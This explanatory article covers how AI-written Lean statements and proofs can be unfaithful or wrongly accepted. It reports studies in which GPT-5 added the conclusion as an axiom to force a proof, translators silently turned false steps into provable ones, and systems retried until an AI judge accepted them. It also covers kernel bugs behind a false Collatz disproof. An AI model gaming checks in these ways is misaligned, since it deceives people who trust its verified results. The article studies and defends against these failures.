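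An AI agent made this kind of error when translating into Lean the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. On paper, readers assume that every matrix in the set has an inverse. In the Lean version, the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies all the hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports that three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

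The *conclusion* may be weaker than intended, often because part of it is missing. One problem in the benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues studied is to prove an inequality and find the cases where the two sides are equal. The formal version includes only the inequality.

Finally, a statement may be *vacuous*, or true only because its assumptions can never all hold. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench involved the smallest period *N* of a sequence, which is the smallest number of places by which one can shift the sequence without changing it. The formal version required that no number below *N* be a period. But zero is below *N*, and shifting by zero places never changes a sequence, so no sequence could meet the requirement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion.

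*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) examined 400 statements that an AI system had translated into Lean. Four classes of error, including changed quantifiers and dropped hypotheses, accounted for 94% of the unfaithful translations.

### Errors in statements that experts relied on

Researchers compare AI provers using benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. Audits of these benchmarks show how hard it is to write the statements correctly, because researchers have good reason to get them right.

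ProofNet is a widely used set of undergraduate textbook exercises. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes three rounds of corrections to ProofNet's Lean 4 version. In each round, the researchers read every statement, examined an AI prover's proofs for signs that it had exploited a flaw, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. They found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries.

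A later audit, *Ground False*, checked 367 ProofNet statements with Lean, an AI judge and human review. It found that 104 (28%) were false and another 100 (27%) were not false but unfaithful. A tester who only tried to disprove the statements would have missed about half of the unfaithful ones. The same procedure found error rates from 4.8% to 60.0% in six other benchmarks, so it matters how carefully people compile a benchmark.

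Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, around 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, Lean could certify a defect, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. The audit shows how much can be found by checks that take little effort. However, 4,833 out of 10,000 is not an error rate, because many of the other findings are warnings, such as a division where the checker couldn't confirm that the divisor was nonzero, and some of those will be harmless. The 13 versions also overlap, so the same defect can occur several times.

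The most carefully prepared statements come from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Mathematicians experienced in Lean spent ten months formalising the main results of 50 papers from this leading journal, then reviewed each statement in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the files and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%). The team fixed these mistakes before publishing the statements.

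In seven other cases the formal statement matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true. One theorem gives an upper limit, with a factor of log ℓ, for a probability. If ℓ is 1, the limit is zero, but the probability is not. Experts would assume that ℓ is at least 2. Nearly all such slips are trivial, but they mean that a formal version can't always match both what the author wrote and what the author meant. Browning and colleagues chose the intended meaning, and asked the authors when it was unclear.

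By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody had reported another mistake. The proofs are good evidence that those 40 statements are true, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because an accidentally weakened statement would have been easier to prove.

A statement can also be correct but have no proof. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu describe a tool that checks released proofs for unapproved axioms and banned proof methods, searches for counterexamples, and scores how well each statement matches the original problem. They found that one system's "released proofs" for the miniF2F benchmark were only the original statements with placeholders instead of proofs. All 635 proofs they audited from two other systems were complete, but the score flagged 15.2% of one system's test problems as mismatched. This figure is rough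 because the score measures text similarity, so it might not distinguish the faithful extreme value theorem from the swapped version, which has the same words in a different order.

### When an AI model writes the statement

People wrote most of the benchmark statements. Increasingly, an AI model translates the problem into Lean, a task called *autoformalisation*, before the same model or another one writes the proof.

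*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) measured how well the two stages work together on miniF2F's 488 competition problems. The best combination proved the original problem in about 36% of cases. Published results of 97% for the best translator and about 70% for the best prover would suggest roughly 68%. A newer prover reached 49% on the test half, or 77.5% if proofs of greatly simplified problems also counted.

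Much of the gap came from the benchmark. More than half of its formal statements differed from the English ones, often by being easier, so the provers' published scores didn't apply to faithful translations. AI judges had also overrated the translators. After the researchers corrected over 300 formal statements, the best combination solved about 70% of a simplified version of the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues measured translation separately. Their agent, based on GPT-5.2, translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean and could consult Lean's error messages. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations, meaning they were grammatical and used existing definitions. Two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that Lean had processed but the judges had rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

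The error messages were the main cause of both the agent's success and its errors. Without tools, the agent produced 54 statements that Lean could process, and the judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. With the error messages, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127, so the share accepted fell from 83% to 63%. An agent that revises its work until the messages stop will sometimes remove the difficult part of the theorem. The extra statements may also have been harder to translate.

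The newest models do much better. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that Lean could process for 94% and 96% of the problems, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted each model's statements for 83% of all the problems. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen these exercises in training. Research mathematics is still harder. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) cites the ShadowBench benchmark, on which the best agent produced code that Lean accepted for 61.8% of research-level statements but faithful code for only 11.2%.

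A translator can also repair a mistake it should have preserved. When people use Lean to check an AI model's reasoning, the repair hides the error they are looking for. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or disprove each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had "silently corrected" the error.

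In one example, the researchers changed the correct answer in a step about 3ˣ = 5 from 45 to 51. A translator that had treated *x* as a real number in the correct version made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered step became vacuously true, and the prover proved it. All four systems trained specifically for translation often corrected errors in this way, while four general-purpose models did so much less often. The specialised system that was best at translating correct steps also corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. Its developers presumably rewarded it for producing statements that a prover could prove.

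### Whether models change the statement to get a proof

A model that writes both the statement and the proof could make its task easier by changing the statement. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. They counted an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed, regardless of the model's intent.

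The study used 303 logic problems in English, each with some premises and a conclusion that might be true, false or uncertain. The model had to write the premises as *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof, and then prove the conclusion or its opposite. No library restricted how the model translated the premises, so it could easily have added an extra axiom to make the proof easier.

In the *unified* design, the model wrote the translation and proof together, under three conditions. In the first, it chose its own answer. In the second, it had to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, or else report failure. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of a model reporting failure. If the premises are consistent, faithful translations can support at most one of the two answers, so a model that proved both must have written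 at least one unfaithful translation.

The researchers found no systematic gaming in these conditions. When the models chose their own answers, they answered "uncertain" for 27% to 43% of the problems, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When told which answer to prove, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. They proved both answers for only a few problems. In one dataset, nearly all of those problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label, but in the other, some of the translations were unfaithful.

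An AI judge examined 124 wrong answers from the unified design and considered the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint seemed to have some effect, as 17 of 49 wrong answers involved an unfaithful translation with it, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

In the *two-stage* design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received this file in a second request, with instructions to add a proof without changing anything else. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it made errors in the translation stage.

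One problem that shows the difference includes the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise establishes that these were the same games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but its final answer was still "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial, and answered "true".

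Comparing the files from the two stages reveals what GPT-5 did, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which is the same in both files. The design may also have encouraged the extra axioms, because the second stage couldn't correct a poor translation.

The reassuring result for the unified design has limits. Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2025, and the AI judge missed some unfaithful translations that the researchers found themselves. One of these turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The researchers looked mainly at wrong answers and contradictions, so they could easily have missed an unfaithful translation that led to the right answer.

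### Checking a statement

The proof may run to thousands of lines, but a person checking for faithfulness can ignore it. They need only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. Seven checks cover the main errors:

| Check | Error it targets | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Try to prove the negation | A false statement, often from a missing hypothesis | Whether the fault is in the translation or the original |
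| Exhibit an object that satisfies all the hypotheses | Vacuity | Whether the object is a typical case |
| Test the definitions on known examples | A wrong domain or definition | Which examples to use and what the right answers are |
| Derive known consequences | A weakened conclusion, changed quantifiers or an added hypothesis | Which consequences the theorem ought to have |
| Translate the statement back without seeing the original | A missing part or a visible change of meaning | Whether the two informal statements mean the same |
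| Write a second formalisation separately and prove the two equivalent | A slip in one of the formal versions | Whether both authors misread the original |
| Compare the proved theorem with a trusted statement file | A statement or axiom that changed during the proof | Whether the trusted statement is faithful |

The tester should try to prove the negation before anyone attempts a proof. For the extreme value theorem without `hne`, this means finding a compact set and a continuous function for which the conclusion fails, and the empty set is enough. Once Lean has accepted a proof of a statement, this check is of little use, because the statement and its negation can't both be true. If the tester can prove neither the statement nor its negation, the statement may be right or the problem may be too hard.

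To *rule out vacuity*, the tester names a particular object and has Lean confirm that it satisfies every hypothesis. For the extreme value theorem, the interval from 0 to 1 and the function *f*(*x*) = *x* work. A single-point set also satisfies the hypotheses, but it's a poor choice because it would still pass if an extra hypothesis had excluded every larger set. In the CombiBench problem, the tester would have failed to find a sequence with a smallest period, even after trying an obvious one such as 0, 1, 0, 1.

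*Definitions* need testing on examples that should satisfy them and examples that shouldn't. Suppose a model writes its own definition of "compact" and requires only that the set be bounded. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 then counts as compact when it shouldn't. If the definition instead requires the set to be finite, the theorem is true and easy to prove, but the interval from 0 to 1, including the endpoints, doesn't count as compact when it should. A tester who tried only one of these sets could miss one of the errors. In their prompt, Browning and colleagues suggested that their AI auditors test special cases of definitions and of the theorems themselves.

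Examples can also expose mistakes in the source. One benchmark problem states that the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* are given by *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1 this gives *x* = 2 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. Exchanging *x* and *u* in the formula gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, which makes both sides 16. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the English problem had *x* and *u* swapped, so even an accurate translation would have been wrong.

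*Deriving consequences* is the best test for the swapped extreme value theorem, but it requires some care. A function with a maximum on a set is bounded above there, so a tester might try to prove in Lean that the formal theorem implies that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded above. The swapped version would pass this test because the consequence is true anyway, and Lean would accept a proof of it that never uses the theorem.

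The tester can avoid this by dropping the hypotheses and testing the conclusion alone, for any set and any function. The faithful conclusion implies that the function is bounded above on the set, since its value at *x* is an upper bound. The swapped conclusion doesn't imply this, because it holds for *f*(*x*) = 1/*x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no upper bound. Lean can therefore disprove the implication. To detect an added hypothesis, the tester can try to apply the theorem to a case it should cover. For example, if someone has required *f* to be differentiable, the theorem can't be applied to the absolute value function on the interval from −1 to 1.

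Mohammad and Sheikh automated a test of consequences. In their system, a language model proposes statements that should or shouldn't follow from the theorem, and Lean tries to prove each one using a few standard proof methods within 30 seconds. These limits make it less likely that Lean will prove a deep result from scratch. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, the system detected 89.6% of the unfaithful ones with a false alarm rate of 3.0%, while an AI judge detected 63.3%. The system looks for the same four classes of error that the benchmark contains, so it may do worse on errors in real use.

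*Translating back* works only if the translator can't guess the intended theorem. The tester should remove the theorem's name and any comments, because a model given the name `extreme_value` may reproduce the textbook theorem instead of translating the formal statement. A translator given only the swapped conclusion should produce something like "for every point of *K*, some point of *K* has a value at least as large". A reader who compares that with the textbook will probably notice that the claim that a maximum exists is missing.

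*A second formalisation* can expose a mistake in the first if its author didn't make the same one. But any two theorems that Lean can prove are logically equivalent, because each can be proved without using the other. The swapped version is "equivalent" to the real extreme value theorem in this sense. The tester should therefore compare the hypotheses and the conclusions separately, or require each proof to use the other statement, as Zhang and colleagues did. They took 40 translations that an expert had confirmed and compared them with 183 other accepted translations of the same sentences. Lean proved 113 of the pairs equivalent. The other 70 remained unresolved and may still be equivalent.

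Despite these gaps, equivalence proofs can reveal errors that human readers miss. *SemantEq* (2026) used them to re-examine pairs that people had labelled equivalent and changed 102 of the labels. In 88 of these cases, reviewers rechecked the pair because the system did not accept it and could prove at most one direction of the equivalence.

A *trusted statement file* contains the definitions and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. Someone other than the prover should write it before the proof exists. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) recommends such files for open problems and mentions two programs, Comparator and SafeVerify, that check a submitted proof against one. This check would have caught the axioms that GPT-5 added in the two-stage experiment. According to Jana and colleagues, mathematicians supplied the target statements when Claude formalised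 Fermat's last theorem.

Rute also points out that the file is only as good as the statement in it. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, many of them open problems, has already needed 511 corrections for unfaithful translations. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from the lemmas in an ordinary preprint. Many people will read the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, but a referee may be the only outsider who compares an obscure lemma with its Lean version.

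### How reliable AI judges are

Reading statements takes an expert's time, so researchers often have a language model judge whether a translation is faithful. The best evidence of how well this works comes from Zhang and colleagues, who accepted a translation only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample of 59 cases. The reviewers agreed with one another on 76% to 91% of cases, so part of the disagreement comes from statements that people also read differently.

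For the GPT-5.2 agent, their figures imply that about 30% of the statements Lean could process were unfaithful, and that the two judges together accepted about 9% of the unfaithful statements and rejected about 9% of the faithful ones. A statement that both judges accepted therefore had about a 4% chance of being unfaithful, down from about 30%. The judges are a useful filter, but one wrong statement in 25 is too many if nobody else will read the accepted statements.

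As translators improve, most of the judges' rejections become false alarms. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of unfaithful statements and rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, only 8% are. Something similar happened with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations, and a review by newer models attributed only four of those rejections to translation errors. However, Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the two models' error rates are unknown.

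A judge becomes much less reliable when a system can retry until the judge accepts its output. The judge that Ospanov and colleagues examined translates each formal statement back into English and compares it with the original. With one attempt per problem, it accepted 49.6% of the translations from a system called Herald, while human reviewers accepted 55.3%. With up to 128 attempts, the judge's figure rose to 97.5%, but the reviewers' rose only to 62.7%.

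More specific instructions seem to help, as they did for people inspecting requirements documents. *Fyan* (2026) compared a single overall judgement with a structured audit of the statement. Of the 22 items that only the audit classified correctly, six involved the scope of a condition, a quantifier or an interval. When the researchers checked the original labels, they found that only 10 of the audit's 39 apparent false alarms were mistakes by the audit.

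An AI judge is most useful when it provides evidence that a person or Lean can check. A grade of 4 out of 10 is hard to act on, since it could reflect a real error or an unfamiliar way of writing the same theorem. If the judge instead reports that the empty set satisfies every hypothesis and has no maximum, Lean can confirm the counterexample, and the author can add the missing hypothesis that the set is nonempty.

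## Errors in the proof checker: the Collatz and Riemann cases

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in formal language, an accepted proof is only as reliable as the checker that accepted it. Proof checkers have few serious errors, and for years it was reasonable to ignore them. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs and began writing proofs too long for anyone to read. In July, two separate checkers accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. In November, a mathematician published 17 million lines of Lean code as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, leaving others to decide whether to believe it.

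### What Lean's acceptance depends on

Lean users rarely write out every step of a proof. They write commands that guide Lean's search for one. Lean uses these commands to build a complete formal proof, which a separate component, the kernel, then checks. The kernel rejects any invalid proof the search produces, so a bug in the search usually does little harm. A kernel bug can be much worse, because in everyday use nothing else checks the proof.

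The kernel checks that a theorem follows from its axioms, but it allows authors to add new ones. Lean has three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. If an author adds a fourth, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. Lean also treats `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom:

```lean
theorem step (n : Nat) : n = n + 1 := sorry

theorem zero_eq_one : 0 = 1 := step 0
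```

Lean gives a warning about the first theorem, which is false and has no proof. The second theorem follows from the first, so the editor shows the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof. The command `#print axioms zero_eq_one` exposes the problem by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the `sorry` placeholder. In a long proof, running this command on the final theorem is enough, because the list covers everything that theorem uses.

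Another warning sign in that list is `Lean.trustCompiler`. It means the proof relies on the result of running compiled code for a calculation the kernel would normally do itself. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that someone can use this to create an invalid proof whenever the compiled code and the kernel would give different results.

Errors can also occur in the software around the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean showed check marks next to a meaningless "proof" of Fermat's last theorem. The fault was in a basic function for extracting pieces of text, and the kernel's logic was sound. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

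### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean manual distinguishes between honest and malicious proof attempts. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious one is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a model that keeps trying until Lean accepts something could find an exploit by accident.

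For an honest proof, the check marks and the list of axioms are usually enough. The manual recommends stronger checks as the risk increases:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | Detects unfinished steps in the theorem itself | Everything the theorem imports |
| List of axioms | Detects placeholders and added axioms anywhere in the proof | The authors of the imported files |
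| Replaying the compiled files through the kernel | Detects theorems that a program added without the kernel's approval | That nobody has tampered with the files or the computer |
| Comparator | Protects against code that changes how Lean reads the statement | Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator, its sandbox and the trusted statement |

Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean compiles them, so a malicious proof could delete the user's files or alter Lean itself. Comparator therefore builds the proof in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof as data, checks the data outside the sandbox, and compares the theorem with a separately written statement.

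The manual calls this the "gold standard" and recommends it for high-risk uses such as competitions with large prizes. But the version it describes ran only Lean's official kernel, so an error in that kernel could still cause it to accept a false theorem.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 in this way, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

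On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that contained no placeholders. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces much of the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator.

Acceptance alone didn't show an error, since a disproof of an open conjecture might be correct. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a small proof of `False`, a statement that should never have a proof. Because anything follows from a false statement, a kernel that accepts this proof would also accept a proof of the Collatz conjecture, or of 0 = 1. The developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

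The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of complicated definition. Lean normally makes this check before a definition reaches the kernel, so only a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly could have triggered the error. De Moura describes the error as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that even people who used Comparator were vulnerable.

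Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but it failed to check something else. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's error, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan reported the error in Lean. Kumar's disproof relied on both errors. Lean's kernel never inspected one part of the proof, and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted that part.

Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that AI models had become strong enough to find this kind of error.

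A third checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from that kernel. Running it as well would not have caught the error.

### How much a second checker adds

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is a good reason to use several checkers to guard against accidental errors, since checkers with unrelated errors rarely miss the same fault.

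This reasoning doesn't apply if a person or an AI model searches for a proof that passes both checkers. The search discards every candidate that either checker rejects, so the proof it produces has passed both, whether or not it is valid. The risk of accepting an invalid proof then depends on whether one that passes both checkers exists and how hard it is to find. Such a proof can exploit a different error in each checker, so the two don't need to share an error.

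De Moura concludes that checking with a separate kernel still works, since the Collatz disproof had to exploit two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. This is fair, because every additional checker with its own code makes it harder to find an invalid proof that passes them all. The most useful checker is one that the search couldn't test against, as the corrected nanoda is for any invalid proof built to pass the old version.

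The Collatz error was one of several. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel error. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Exploiting it required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who used Comparator.

In August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed fixes for five *soundness* errors, which can let Lean accept a false theorem, and for one further possible case. The five included Hulin's error and the Collatz error. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator without a separate checker.

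*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness errors in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. The number found in 2026 may depend more on the tools people used to look for them than on the quality of the kernels.

It's less clear whether AI models exploit such errors on their own initiative. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. That is one person's experience, but he works on Lean and would probably hear of a case. Future agents under stronger pressure to produce an accepted proof might behave differently.

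Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of them, had 36 by early December. Breitner thought the real solution was a *verified* checker, one with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and he wrote one called con-leche. If the proof is right, searching for programming mistakes in con-leche should be futile. Users still have to trust the proof, the set theory it assumes, and the computer that runs con-leche.

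### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he published a four-page note and the Lean files, but no written proof, because the machine-generated draft was more than 250,000 pages long. The files prove five theorems, including a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, some of which are close relatives of the zeta function.

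The newspaper expected the checking to take weeks. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The communities applied four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the announcement. The criteria are that the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

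The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a detailed log of his own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported most of these results on the day of the announcement:

| Possible failure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A step is missing or doesn't work | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Compare the five theorems with a file that imports only Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library | All five match |
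| Someone has altered Mathlib | Compare its 8,322 compiled files with the official copies | Identical |
| The proof contains a placeholder or an extra assumption | List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| A program added theorems without the kernel's approval | Replay every file through the kernel | All accepted |
| Lean's kernel has an error | Run nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | All three accept |
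| Malicious code interferes with the checking | Have nanoda and con-leche check an inert export | Both accept |

An *inert* export contains the finished proof as data, with no code for Lean to run. This one takes up about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland had compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, which included the fix for the Collatz error but still had the text-handling error that Trail of Bits found. So if the files had contained malicious code, successful compilation alone would have been weak evidence.

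### Why the statement was easier to trust

The statement was unusually easy to check because, as Sutherland points out, Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis. That definition is a few lines long and matches the informal version, in which every complex number *s* where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value but Lean has to assign it one.

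*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adapted it to suit his proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had also examined the statement.

Other famous theorems are harder to check in this respect. Xena's post discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

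Deriving an equivalent statement can reveal an error in a definition even if every comparison with Mathlib succeeds. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland also tested whether he could use Alpöge's proof to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

For example, Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and let *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

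σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + exp(*H*ₙ) ln(*H*ₙ)

for every positive whole number *n*. For *n* = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.8. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so a reader can check its formal version without trusting Mathlib's definition of that function. If the definition were wrong, the derivation would probably fail.

Deriving a consequence was a weak test of the extreme value theorem because Lean could prove the consequence without the theorem. This is much less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody knew how to prove any statement equivalent to it.

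### How independent the checks were

The checkers differ in useful ways. Nanoda is a separate program in another language, and con-leche has a formal proof of its correctness. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that kernels written in C# and Java also accepted the original proof. Lean4lean probably adds less assurance, because part of its code came from the official kernel.

Some of the runs in Sutherland's log ended without accepting or rejecting the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron (another verified checker) that came with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported that type and accepted the proof. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. These reruns differ from the harmful practice of retrying until something passes, because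 no checker had rejected the proof and Sutherland didn't change it between runs.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the developer's AI was involved in both the proof and its verification. An agent could set up a run or report its result incorrectly. Sutherland reduced this risk by publishing the exported proof, instructions for checking it, and logs. Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Many of them may have used Claude as well, but the kernels' results don't depend on who runs them, and anyone who doubts the logs can rerun the checks.

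### The unfinished runs and the shorter proof

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two of Sutherland's runs were still unfinished on 22 November. One was checking the full export with Lean's own kernel, and the other was Comparator's complete procedure. Both were slow because Lean's kernel uses only one processor thread. By then he had replayed every file through the kernel, and Comparator's statement and axiom checks had passed in one run. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so someone else had presumably finished a similar run.

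On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, also produced with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. ITHome reports that an ordinary computer can build it in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. This makes it practical for many more people to repeat the checks.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator's full procedure finished running on the compact edition on 26 November. It confirmed the five statements, and six kernels accepted the proof, including Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels and both verified checkers. Rubinstein had to run Comparator without its sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

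The two runs on Alpöge's original files are still incomplete, but these results make them less important for deciding whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, since a valid short proof is enough even if the long one contains an error. The shorter proof is a rewrite of the same argument, not a separate discovery, but the kernels checked it without relying on the original.

### A valid proof that mathematicians don't yet understand

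There is very strong evidence that the statement is right and the proof is valid, but mathematicians' understanding of the proof is much less advanced. Alpöge said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He told readers to rely on the Lean code if in doubt. The shorter proof has no accompanying paper, and its developers say that no mathematician has read it in full.

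Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has begun writing a guide to the argument for the zeta function with the help of Claude and other AI models. The 265-page second draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and other estimates, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. These gaps are in the explanation, so they don't cast doubt on the formal proof, but a reader of the guide couldn't yet verify the whole argument without Lean.

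Other work divides the proof into parts that people can study separately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps 14 components. In one test, two kernels confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis follows from a particular estimate about prime numbers, which was an explicit assumption. A mathematician can therefore concentrate on how the proof establishes the estimate, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

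The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* gives the same conditions. So the listing doesn't mean the institute has found a fault in the proof. Even if a qualifying outlet had published the proof on the day it was announced, the institute could not have considered awarding the prize before November 2028.

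## Software that passes its tests and is still wrong

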